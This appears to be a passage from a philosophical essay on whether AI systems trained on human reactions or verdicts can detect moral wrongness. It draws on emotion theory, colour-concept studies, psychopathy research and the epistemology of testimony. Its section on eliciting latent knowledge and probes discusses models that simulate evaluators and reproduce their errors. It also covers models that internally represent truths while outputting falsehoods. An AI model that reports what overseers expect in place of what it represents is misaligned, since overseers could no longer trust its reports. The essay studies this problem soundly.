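The check still relies on an assumption about value, though one few people would object to. Collisions show which situations lead to crashes, but the researchers treated crashes as bad when they set the penalty. A harder problem is that no one can tell from a pulse what the driver was reacting to. McDuff and Kapoor describe it only as a sign of situations that go with high arousal, and people can be aroused by excitement as well as fear. Since an emotion is fitting only in relation to its target, no one could sort fitting fears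 from misfires using the pulse recordings alone.

Developers can test a danger detector against crashes, but they can test a wrongness detector only against moral judgements they already trust, because no event is accepted as a sign of wrongness by everyone, whatever their moral views. In the mockery case, the moderator could ask the man how he felt, or find out whether he avoided his friends afterwards. Either would be good evidence that he was hurt. But people can be hurt without being wronged, and someone whose friend betrays their secret is wronged even if they never find out and are never hurt. Early makers of thermometers faced a similar problem, because they had no independent measure of temperature.

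### The misfire test

A detector of value and a predictor of feelings can differ only on misfires, where people's feelings aren't fitting. The table compares the two on three invented clips, counting "wrong" as a match for a prediction of indignation.

| Clip | What viewers feel | Detector of wrongness | Predictor of feelings | Which output training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man kicks a dog for fun | Most feel fitting indignation | Wrong | Indignation | Neither |
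| A gay couple hold hands, shown to viewers in a homophobic society | Most feel unfitting indignation | Not wrong | Indignation | The predictor's |
| A man makes an innocent remark | One viewer with a hangover feels unfitting indignation | Not wrong | No indignation | Neither |

During training, developers compare the model's output with what viewers reported. A model that correctly calls the couple's behaviour harmless therefore incurs a loss. On Hutton's figures of 800 fitting emotions and 200 misfires, a perfect detector of value would disagree with the reports 200 times. Even if it lowered its confidence to 80% to allow for this, its average loss under the usual logarithmic measure would be 0.50. A model that correctly predicted every reported emotion with near certainty would have a loss close to zero, and training adjusts a model towards the lower loss.

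This objection applies only to misfires that a model can predict. Nothing in the clip of the innocent remark shows that a viewer has a hangover, so neither model could predict that viewer's indignation, and training does not favor copying it. If all misfires were unpredictable in this way, the best predictor of what viewers typically feel might also be a good detector of value.

But viewers who learned their habits of feeling from the same society tend to misfire at the same things. Many misfires are therefore predictable, and collecting more reactions from that society does not remove them. If all thirteen viewers misfire on the same fifth of clips, the majority is right only 80% of the time rather than 99.3%.

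The obvious test is to show the system cases in which people's emotions misfire and see whether it copies them. This is feasible for fear, because biologists can establish that a spider is harmless without relying on anyone's fear of it. For indignation, the tester has to make a moral judgement to decide which reactions are misfires. A tester who shared the viewers' homophobia would count the system's right answer about the couple as an error. The mockery clip would suit this test poorly, because the amused viewers and the pained ones may all have had fitting emotions.

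### Reporting the truth or simulating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI safety report, studies the same problem without involving morality. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Under some plans the diamond stays in place, and under others a thief takes it and tampers with the camera so that the footage looks the same. The system must represent the tampering in some way to predict the footage. Its developers want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

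They can train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on these. A "direct translator" finds out from the system's own model where the diamond is and expresses this in human terms. A "human simulator" answers with whatever a person would conclude from the footage. The two agree whenever people get the answer right, but if a thief tampers undetectably with the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Christiano and colleagues add that if people make any mistakes in labelling the training cases, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

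In the mockery case, a direct translator would indicate whether the friends are wronging the man, and a simulator would predict what viewers would feel after watching the clip. Testing for this difference requires less moral agreement than the misfire test. Mazeika and colleagues removed the sound from their clips, so a researcher could give a system the soundtrack that the viewers never heard. If the friends' words turned out to be vicious and the output still matched the reactions to the silent clip, the system would be simulating those viewers. If the output changed, the system might be detecting the wrong, but it might also be simulating viewers who could hear. On a response-dependent view of value, simulating viewers who could hear could be enough, provided that the responses of these better-informed viewers were the ones that counted.

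The moral case is harder than the diamond case in two other ways. First, Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to straightforward questions about the outside world and set aside the complexity of human values. Second, the vault system has to represent tampering to predict the footage, whereas a system that predicts reactions needs to represent wrongness only if that improves its predictions.

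In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the informal argument into theorems. They imagine an evaluator who rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes with a learnable pattern during training, as viewers who share a prejudice do, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator.

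Another of their theorems covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally on the training cases, it may still produce a simulator. So deleting every known misfire from the reaction data would not guarantee a detector of value. The theorems do not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings instead of judging it by its answers alone. They also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, so applying them to wrongness assumes that both have the same concept of it.

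Experiments suggest that looking inside a model can help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the arithmetic task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he accepts 23 + 14 = 47. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method closed 75% of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's errors and one that had learned the correct answers.

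A model can thus represent the right answer internally while giving another person's wrong answer. A system trained on misfires might likewise contain a signal about value that does not reach its output. But Mallen and colleagues trained their models on correct answers as well as wrong ones, and they had correct answers to train the probes on. Someone looking for value in a system trained on reactions has no comparable source of correct answers.

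Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) show the difference most clearly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained models to speak as historical figures and tested them on false claims that people of the period accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scored each claim from the model's internal activity, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. In the larger model, the training moved the claims by only 0.05, so the model could speak as Darwin while its internal activity still represented the aether claim as false.

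A researcher could repeat the experiment with a moral claim that many people once accepted, such as "slavery is permissible". A model playing a slave owner might assert the claim while a probe marked it as false. Physics supplied the label "false" for the claim about the aether, but present opinion would supply it for the claim about slavery. The result would therefore show that the model distinguishes past opinion from present opinion, but not that it distinguishes opinion from moral truth.

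*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model under graded levels of oversight, then asking it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would give. To use this for morality, developers would first have to rank evaluators by moral insight.

### What probes find inside language models

Several groups have used probes to look for moral representations in language models. In an early example, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, questions about actions, such as "Should I lie?", and found the main direction along which its representations varied. An action's position along this "moral direction" correlated with people's ratings in two surveys. They concluded that the model reflected the norms of the people who wrote its training text, and denied that such models offer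 a view on "what is actually right or wrong".

More recent studies use larger models and finer categories. Many rely on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. To find a direction for care, for instance, they took a model's average internal activity on scenarios about care and subtracted its average on contrasting scenarios. They then checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation.

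The directions separated the labelled posts even in models trained only to predict text, though in the weakest cases they may have done little better than chance. Models can therefore acquire moral categories without any reaction data. Adding a direction to a model's internal activity also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation.

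A probe can detect that a sentence has moral content without distinguishing right from wrong. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to distinguish moral sentences from neutral sentences on similar topics. The probes did this almost perfectly, though on only 16 test sentences per moral foundation. Such a probe could respond in the same way to "mocking a friend is cruel" and "defending a friend is kind".

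Reblitz-Richardson's probes for different foundations also had something in common. Their directions had an average similarity of 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and grammaticality. What they share might be morality, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it might be emotional charge, because moral sentences tend to be emotional too. The study did not include the comparison needed to tell which it is.

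The emotional explanation deserves serious consideration. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) found that language models have an internal direction for whether news is good or bad, and that pushing a model along it makes its responses to neutral prompts more positive. Emotional wording also shifts models' moral ratings, but *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* found no such systematic shift in human annotators. A representation that looks moral may therefore partly reflect emotional tone, and tone may affect models' moral judgments in a way it does not affect people's.

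Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, directly tested whether models separate virtues from vices. They examined how 23 models represent 16,135 actions from Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's training data. For each model, they averaged the internal representations of typical caring actions and compared the result with the average for typical harmful ones. If a model represented care and harm as opposites, the two averages would point in opposite directions. In 18 of the 23 models they pointed in broadly the same direction, possibly because caring and harmful actions both concern how people treat one another. The averages for sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions in every model.

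The match with human judgement was also weak within each category. For example, people regard killing as a more typical harm than slapping, but the models' representations reflected such gradations only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.37 even at each model's best layer. Probes meant to reconstruct an action's full moral profile accounted for at most 26% of the variation.

Li and colleagues then trained four models to reproduce people's verdicts, using 251,334 judgements from the same collection. Accuracy quickly rose to between 69% and 78%, but the models' internal categories hardly changed. A system can therefore learn to output people's moral verdicts without learning to organise actions as people do. So when a system gives the verdict a person would, a moderator can't assume it got there by representing wrongness.

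None of these studies can separate a representation of wrongness from a representation of what people call wrong, because all the moral labels came from people or from models trained on people's writing. A probe trained on such labels finds whatever best predicts them. To separate the two, researchers would need actions that people misjudge and some independent way of knowing whether those actions are wrong.

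Probes can still rule out simpler explanations. Yu and colleagues compared moral violations with breaches of convention, and a similar comparison could show whether a system distinguishes the mockery from bad table manners. The comparison that Reblitz-Richardson left out could show whether a supposed moral signal is only a response to emotional language.

### Could value be the simplest explanation of reactions?

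A defender of second-hand perception might reply that a model could come to represent value because value explains most reactions. As a precedent, Friedl and colleagues cite Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Similarly, a model might best predict indignation at bullying, theft and betrayal by detecting whether someone is being wronged. Prejudices would then be exceptions that the model had to learn separately, and a model with limited capacity might not learn them.

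The defender is right that enough pressure towards simplicity can favour value over feelings. Suppose a model's penalty is its number of errors on 1,000 clips plus c for each rule it uses. A detector of value uses 100 rules and makes 200 errors, one for each misfire. A full predictor of feelings uses 300 rules and makes no errors. The detector's penalty is 200 + 100c and the predictor's is 300c, so the detector has the lower penalty if c is above 1.

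But the model could also use a shortcut such as "people will be indignant if someone in the clip looks upset". If the shortcut needs 10 rules and makes 280 errors, its total is 280 + 10c, which is lower than the detector's when c is above about 0.9. The detector would then never have the lowest total. If the shortcut made 400 errors, the detector would have the lowest total when c is between 1 and about 2.2. Whether a preference for simplicity favours detecting value therefore depends on how well simple cues predict people's reactions.

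The evidence is mixed on whether these systems rely on superficial cues. In McDuff and Kapoor's study, the signal learned from drivers was more useful than the obvious shortcut, distance to the wall. But the model that Asanuma and colleagues tested labelled a clip of an assault "romantic", the kind of error that reliance on superficial cues would produce.

Work on the diamond problem also gives the defender only limited support. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that need a lot of computation, and judged that this gives the direct translator a meaningful advantage but does not solve the problem by itself. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. Moral cases could easily be like this. Viewers react within seconds to what they can see, but working out whether the friends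 are wronging the man may require knowing how they have treated him for years.

The comparison with Neptune also faces a philosophical objection. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in the 1970s that explaining people's moral judgements does not require moral facts. On this view, a model could predict indignation from the man's flinch, his friends' persistence and the viewers' psychology, without also representing wrongness. A realist might answer that wrongness consists in some pattern among facts like these, so a model that represents the pattern represents wrongness. Even then, researchers looking inside the model would need their own moral judgements to decide which of its many patterns was the right one.

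Even if the defender is right about models with limited capacity, the benefit could disappear as developers improve them. A larger model can also learn the exceptions, and learning shared prejudices lowers its loss. Beyond a certain point, a model would get better at predicting reactions by copying emotional misfires more accurately. A moderator choosing between two versions of a system could not assume that the higher-scoring one detects value better.

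## Asking whether value can be grasped without feeling

The man's friends might challenge the verdict on different grounds, arguing that a system that has never been hurt or embarrassed cannot know what is wrong with mocking anyone. Even if the system passed every test for detecting value, that would not answer their objection, since a Geiger counter detects radiation without grasping what it is.

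The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes a similar thought from the philosopher Herbert Feigl, who in 1958 imagined a Martian with no compassion or piety watching people commemorate an armistice. The Martian can predict everything they will do and say but, according to Feigl, would still lack the empathy that depends on having had such feelings. A perfect reaction predictor with no feelings would be in the same position, so the friends have a point only if a sound moral verdict requires what the Martian lacks.

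### Mary and Irene

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known example of this kind in 1982. In it, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. In a survey of the general public, 82% of respondents said that Mary could not have known this in her room.

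Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. Many philosophers reject that conclusion but accept that Mary gains something. David Lewis held that she gains only abilities, such as imagining and recognising red. Earl Conee held that she gains acquaintance, a direct familiarity with red that is neither a skill nor knowledge of a fact. Others think she gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. On all these accounts, Mary was already right, while still in her room, that ripe tomatoes are red.

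In 2002 the philosopher Peter Goldie described a similar case about value. Irene, an "icy-cool ice-scientist", had such a sheltered upbringing that she has never felt fear. She knows all the dangers of walking on ice, and she knows that people in danger usually feel afraid and try to escape. She can truthfully say that thin ice is dangerous and merits fear. One day, out on the ice, she feels afraid for the first time. Goldie thinks this fear changes how she understands the ice's danger, and compares the change to suddenly seeing a hidden shape in a drawing.

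Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, examines several versions of Goldie's argument. The most promising one runs roughly as follows:

1. For something to be dangerous is for it to merit fear.
2. Fully understanding that something merits fear requires knowing what fear feels like.
3. Irene cannot know what fear feels like until she has felt it.
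4. Until then, she cannot fully understand that the ice is dangerous.

If we replace "dangerous" with "wrong" and "fear" with "indignation", the same argument implies that a system without feelings cannot fully understand its own judgment of the mockery.

The first premise is open to doubt. Thin ice is dangerous to people if it is likely to harm them, whatever they ought to feel about it. As Blaiklock notes, the premise is more plausible about what is fearsome than about what is dangerous. Likewise, even if the argument applies to the verdict that the mockery is shameful, it might not apply to the verdict that it is harmful.

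Blaiklock's main criticism is that Goldie exaggerates how much Irene's understanding changes. When someone switches from seeing a rabbit to seeing a duck in the duck-rabbit drawing, every part of it looks different, and the ears become a bill. Irene's thought changes much less. She still thinks that dangerous things merit fear, and has only learned what fear is like. If fear had turned out to feel like shame, she could have fitted that feeling into her understanding just as easily.

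Irene also gains less from fear than Mary gains from sight. Mary can put away her light meter once she sees colours, but Irene would be unwise to stop checking the ice, because people often fear harmless things and feel safe in real danger. Experience also matters more for some concepts than for others. Seeing red seems central to understanding what red is, whereas seeing gold adds little to a chemist's understanding of gold. No one has ever seen copernicium, an unstable synthetic element, and this doesn't seem to limit scientists' understanding of it. Blaiklock thinks evaluative concepts depend on emotional experience less than the concept of red depends on sight, but more than the concept of gold does.

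The comparison with shame damages Goldie's view less than it seems to, because shame is also unpleasant. If Irene had found fear delightful, she would have struggled to see why danger merited it. Perhaps understanding value requires some experience of things going well or badly for someone one cares about, but no particular emotion.

Blaiklock reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that valuing something involves being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it. Someone who had never felt any emotion might know which emotions were appropriate in a situation, but would not understand why. People who have some emotions can often imagine one they have never felt. Conee describes someone who can picture cherry red after learning that it lies midway between two reds she has seen. Irene might similarly have imagined fear before she stepped onto the ice.

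A system without feelings would have no feelings of its own to start from, so it would resemble Data, the android in *Star Trek*, more than Irene. The philosopher Michelle Montague supposes that Data has no emotions, and suggests that he can know what has value without really knowing what value is. Blaiklock likewise allows that a being without emotions might apply evaluative concepts correctly. If Montague and Blaiklock are right, the friends have identified a real gap in the system's understanding, but that gap gives the moderator no reason to think the verdict is false.

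### What comes before the feeling

No one can feel pain on another person's behalf without first seeing, hearing or believing something about what is happening to them. Perception seems different, since a person needs no earlier awareness of a tomato to see that it is red. In *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, Milona and Naar ask whether this difference undermines the idea that emotions give people access to value.

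Their main example resembles the mockery case. A mother arrives early at her son's school, sees his classmates mocking and pushing him, and becomes angry. According to an argument from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, two things explain her anger: what she sees and believes about the boys' behaviour, and her disposition to get angry at such behaviour. Wrongness is not part of the explanation, whereas the redness of a tomato helps explain why someone experiences red.

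Milona and Naar reply that perception has intermediate steps too. The round opening of a jar casts different patterns of light on the eye from different angles, and the visual system treats them all as signs of roundness. The opening still causes the experience, because if it had not been round, the viewer would not normally have received any such pattern. Similarly, the mother would have been just as angry if the boys had taunted her son for being tall instead of shoving him into the mud. Her anger depends on her seeing some form of mistreatment, and she might not have seen any if there had been no moral reason to object.

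This reply has a drawback. Milona and Naar advise defenders of the perceptual theory to hold that basic emotions, such as anger and fear, do not require an earlier evaluation. If the mother had to know that the boys were being cruel before she could get angry, her anger would not be the source of her moral knowledge. But if she starts only from non-moral facts, a system without feelings could start from the same ones. It could represent the shove, the taunt and the look on the boy's face, and it could learn to group the shove with the taunt, because a model that predicts anger well has to learn which events provoke it.

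On the perceptual theory, the mother's anger presents the boys' behaviour as wrong, which gives her some justification, without further argument, for believing that it is wrong. The system would still lack this step, the most important one, because its output represents only that she will be angry. Her anger may also direct her attention, as Irene's fear makes the cracking of the ice stand out from everything else. A system can learn which details people react to, but nothing in the scene would matter to it.

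Müller describes a classical view on which people are aware of something's value before they respond to it emotionally. On this view, the mother would have recognised the cruelty before she felt angry, and a system's lack of anger would not by itself prevent it from recognising it too. Defenders of the view would still have to explain how she recognised it.

Because emotions depend on earlier states, the moderator also has to consider where her own feelings come from. Milona and Naar argue that an emotion can directly justify a moral belief only if it starts from something like perception or memory, which records events without relying on anyone's opinion of them. An emotion that starts from another person's report can still support an inference, but the inference depends on the report being true. If the moderator becomes indignant after reading the system's description of the clip, her indignation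 does not independently confirm the verdict, and she would do better to watch the clip.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

Thought experiments about Mary and Irene rely on intuition, but researchers can study people who have never had a certain kind of experience. The philosopher John Locke gave the example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are "yellow" but takes the word to refer to their texture. In 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested how much blind people know about colour in a study of 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people.

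*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study's three experiments. In one, participants named a common colour for each object and judged whether two objects of the same kind would be the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and thought this less likely for two books.

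Participants could have answered from memory about strawberries and stop signs, so another experiment used invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that its people used for power. Both groups again expected colours to be consistent among natural objects, and among artificial objects whose colour served a purpose. Participants also explained why objects had their colours. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group cited convention, and about a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see.

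Marina Bedny, the senior author, told the National Eye Institute in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys in-depth understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that some blind participants thought polar bears were black to absorb heat, which is a sensible explanation for the wrong colour. A system might similarly give a coherent explanation of why an act is wrong when it is not, so the moderator should not treat a good explanation as proof of a correct verdict.

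Blind people may also know colours without using that knowledge as sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) cites an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which participants judged how similar colour words were. In brain scans, these similarities showed up in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related areas in blind people. This suggests that two people can make similar judgements about colour by different means.

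### How closely language models match human colour judgements

Blind people can still touch a banana, whereas a language model trained only on text has no senses. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the objects, such as a fairy tale book, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual.

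Individual blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual participants, blind or sighted. All three groups gave more colours to the objects in which colour served a purpose.

The explanations differed more. A sighted participant said the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said such books were for children and colours caught children's attention. GPT-4's explanation for the instruction manual began with "Most I've seen", although this version had never received an image. A system that described the mockery as painful to watch might likewise be repeating how people talk, so the moderator should not take this as evidence of feeling.

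Other researchers have asked models how similar pairs of colours are, which lets them draw a map on which similar colours lie close together. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), found that language models' ratings reproduced the colour wheel, on which red lies nearer to orange than to green. Training on images as well as text did not give a model a particular advantage on visual judgements. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents similar maps of colours and consonants for GPT-4.

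*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) makes a stricter comparison, using an algorithm that matches two sets of colours without their names, based only on the similarities within each set. If the algorithm pairs the model's red with people's red, and so on for the rest, each colour must have the same place in both patterns of similarity. The algorithm matched GPT-4's colours well with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's less well.

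Matching patterns of similarity judgements do not show what any colour looks like to anyone, or whether it looks like anything. Two people whose colour experiences were systematically reversed relative to each other might still agree on how similar any two colours are. Success with colour also does not guarantee success with emotion, as Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors about viewers' feelings showed.

### What psychopathy suggests about moral judgement

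People high in psychopathy, a set of traits that includes weak empathy and persistent antisocial behaviour, offer a more direct comparison than the analogy with colour vision. If moral knowledge depends on feeling, they should have trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

Psychologists test this by asking whether an act would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three say talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but hitting would not. In a small study by the psychologist James Blair, psychopathic offenders tended to say that none of the acts they were asked about would be acceptable, even with permission. One explanation is that they did not empathise with victims, and so did not see suffering as a reason against harming people that applies even when someone in authority allows it.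 Another is that they wanted to look good and condemned everything to be safe.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. The prisoners sorted acts into moral and conventional wrongs in a forced-choice test, which reduced their incentive to condemn everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. People with weak empathy therefore seem able to know which acts count as moral wrongs, at least in a test with simple examples.

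Later work found a narrower difference. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) separated two kinds of wrong that earlier studies had often combined, and found that among members of the public, psychopathic traits affected judgements about frightening people but had little effect on judgements about physically harming them. Broken bones are easy to recognise as harm, but someone insensitive to other people's fear may not see why causing it is so bad. If the same is true of AI, a system without feelings might be least reliable about wrongs that mainly cause distress, such as mockery. Training on reaction data might partly make up for this, because the system could learn from records of people's pain which events distress them.

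People can also know a moral standard without accepting it. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an experiment in which some American participants said whether they personally found an action in a moral dilemma acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is related both to what people think society condemns and to their own standards. Similarly, if an AI system accurately predicted what people condemn, that would not show that it uses the same standard in its own decisions.

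### Knowing about value and having the concept

The colour studies are good evidence that people and models can learn second-hand how a set of qualities is organised, which things have them and what others will say about them. The psychopathy studies suggest, less firmly, that people with unusually little empathy can also tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. But no correlation between judgements could establish that a blind person or a language model is acquainted with red, in the sense of knowing what it looks like. Most people think that even Mary, who knew far more about colour than either, did not know this.

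There is more disagreement about whether someone without the experience can have the concept at all. The philosopher Michael Brady suggested that a "full or adequate grasp" of danger seems to require having felt fear. Blaiklock points out that requiring fear for a full grasp is very different from requiring it for an adequate one. Irene could have lacked a full grasp and still been talking about danger all along, but if her grasp was inadequate, she was using a word she did not really understand. Similarly, a system with an inadequate grasp of wrongness might mean no more by "the mockery is wrong" than that people tend to object to such things.

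The blind participants make the stricter claim hard to believe. Someone who says that stop signs are red so that drivers will notice them is clearly talking about red, even if she has never seen it. However, she knows what it is like to perceive a quality through her other senses. People high in psychopathy likewise have some emotions. None of these studies tested a being that had never felt or perceived anything. They therefore count against Goldie's claim that each evaluative concept depends on its own emotion more than against Blaiklock's claim that understanding value requires some emotion or other.

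It is also uncertain whether all AI systems lack emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found representations of 171 emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations varied with how positive or negative a conversation was, and they influenced the model's output. The researchers concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning states that work like emotions, but did not claim that it feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes this conclusion. It argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, as well as influencing behaviour, and that the evidence that Claude's representations do this is weak. If a model did have states that worked like indignation, and the mockery itself triggered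 them, its access to value would not be wholly derivative, because it would be responding to the friends' behaviour as well as predicting how viewers would respond. It would still have learned to respond this way largely from human writing. The moderator would then need to know whether the model's own emotions were fitting, as she would with any viewer's.

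## Testing whether the system knows value by testimony

Most people know that the Earth orbits the Sun only because someone told them. In the same way, a system that neither detects value nor feels anything might know that the mockery is wrong. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony, where "testimony" means any case of one person telling another something. This account requires less of the system than second-hand perception does, but it still requires that someone told the system something and that the system could take it in.

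### Who told the system anything?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an influential definition by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. On his definition, a speaker testifies to a claim by making a statement that is evidence for it and offering the statement as evidence. The speaker must also be competent to state the claim truly, and must address people who need evidence on an open question.

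An annotator who reads "mocking a friend in front of others" and answers "it's wrong" comes close to meeting these conditions. She is answering a question from researchers and presumably offers her answer as true. Her competence is less certain, because some paid workers may click at random to finish sooner. A random label can be right by luck, but that does not seem to be enough for knowledge. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Fred, who is normally reliable, makes up a story about where Barney spent the day, and it happens to be true. Wilma believes him but does not seem to know where Barney was.

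A pulse reading fails Coady's test entirely. The shrinking pulse waves of the drivers in McDuff and Kapoor's study may have been evidence of danger, in the way that a footprint is evidence of a visitor, but the drivers did not offer them to anyone as evidence.

Grimaces are harder to classify. *Testimonial knowledge* counts nods and pointing as testimony, so testimony does not require words. A grimace can be a message if someone makes it for another person to see, as the museum visitors who exaggerated their expressions for the game character arguably did. The three viewers who felt pain at the mockery were not sending a message, even if the pain showed on their faces. By the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's broader definition, something can count as testimony because a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information. But her definition still requires an act of communication, which excludes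 an involuntary wince.

Much reaction data consists of people's reports of their feelings rather than involuntary reactions such as winces. A worker who enters "amusement, 7 out of 10" is testifying to her own amusement, which she is well placed to know about, but she isn't testifying about the friends' conduct. Reports of anger are the clearest exception in the Video Cognitive Empathy dataset, because the instructions defined anger partly as a response to something unfair. A system could learn by testimony what people felt from these reports, but almost no one has told it that anything was wrong. The testimony account therefore fits verdict data and general text much better than reaction data.

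### Can the system take anyone's word?

Annotators address researchers, not the model, which may not exist yet. Edward Hinchman and other defenders of the "assurance view" would think this matters a great deal. They hold that telling someone something means inviting that person to trust you, and that the invitation helps to justify the hearer's belief. No annotator invited the model to trust her. But Lackey describes a case in which a stranger, Evelyn, eavesdrops as your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open. Evelyn seems to have as good a reason as you do to believe it, although your friend assured her of nothing. If so, it makes little difference that the annotators weren't addressing the model.

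It is less clear that the model can believe what it overhears. The philosopher Graham compares testimony to a handshake, in which the speaker offers a belief and the hearer understands and accepts it. *Testimonial knowledge* adds that the hearer's belief must be based on the testimony, not merely caused by it. If a man croaks "I feel fine" and you conclude that he has a cold, his words caused your belief, but you didn't base it on his testimony.

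Labels change a model, but those changes may not amount to accepting what the annotators asserted. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to speak as historical figures, and the models asserted claims that their internal activity still represented as false, so a model's output does not establish what it believes. Li and colleagues found that training on people's verdicts made models more accurate but hardly changed their internal categories, which looks more like learning what to say than coming to believe it.

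If training does involve trust, it may be the wrong kind. In another of Lackey's cases, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin tells him. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes this but does not know it, because he would have believed it even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Similarly, if someone had swapped every "wrong" and "fine" in a set of verdict data, the same training would have produced a system that approved of the mockery. The system is slightly less credulous than Quinn, though, because a single false label will clash with the labels on similar cases, and a model that fits the general pattern may never learn it. This gives some protection against one dishonest annotator, but none against annotators who share a prejudice.

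Philosophers disagree about whether hearers need independent reasons to think a speaker reliable. Reductionists hold that they do. Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe a speaker unless something counts against doing so, which helps explain how a three-year-old can learn from her parents. One case against non-reductionism is a notebook dropped by aliens and written in what appears to be English. The finder has no particular reason to doubt it, but would be irrational to believe it. A network trained from scratch on moral labels has no more reason to trust them than the finder has to trust the notebook. If anyone has such reasons, it is the developers who chose and tested the annotators.

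The moderator can avoid many of these difficulties by treating herself as the hearer and the system as a go-between. Lackey describes a creationist teacher, Stella, who has read the textbooks and teaches her pupils that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not believe it. The pupils can apparently come to know it from her even though she does not know it herself. A system that believed nothing might pass on the annotators' knowledge in the same way.

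Testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) therefore proposes another approach, modelling these systems as if they were human testifiers. Such a model can be useful without being literally true. The moderator can ask what she would ask of a human source, such as how often it has been right, without deciding whether the system intends to communicate.

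### When the annotators disagree

Suppose thirteen people gave verdicts on the clip instead of reporting their feelings, and nine answered "wrong" and four "not wrong". If a developer stores only the majority label, it is not obvious that the crowd has told anyone the mockery is wrong.

Some philosophers think a group can testify to something none of its members believes. The encyclopedia's example is a report by the UN Population Commission. Its 47 members had divided up the research and knew the trends in different regions, so none of them believed the combined claim until the report came out. But the commission had a mandate to report, whereas the thirteen annotators may never have met, and a developer chose the rule that combined their answers into a single label. It seems more natural to treat the annotators as separate witnesses.

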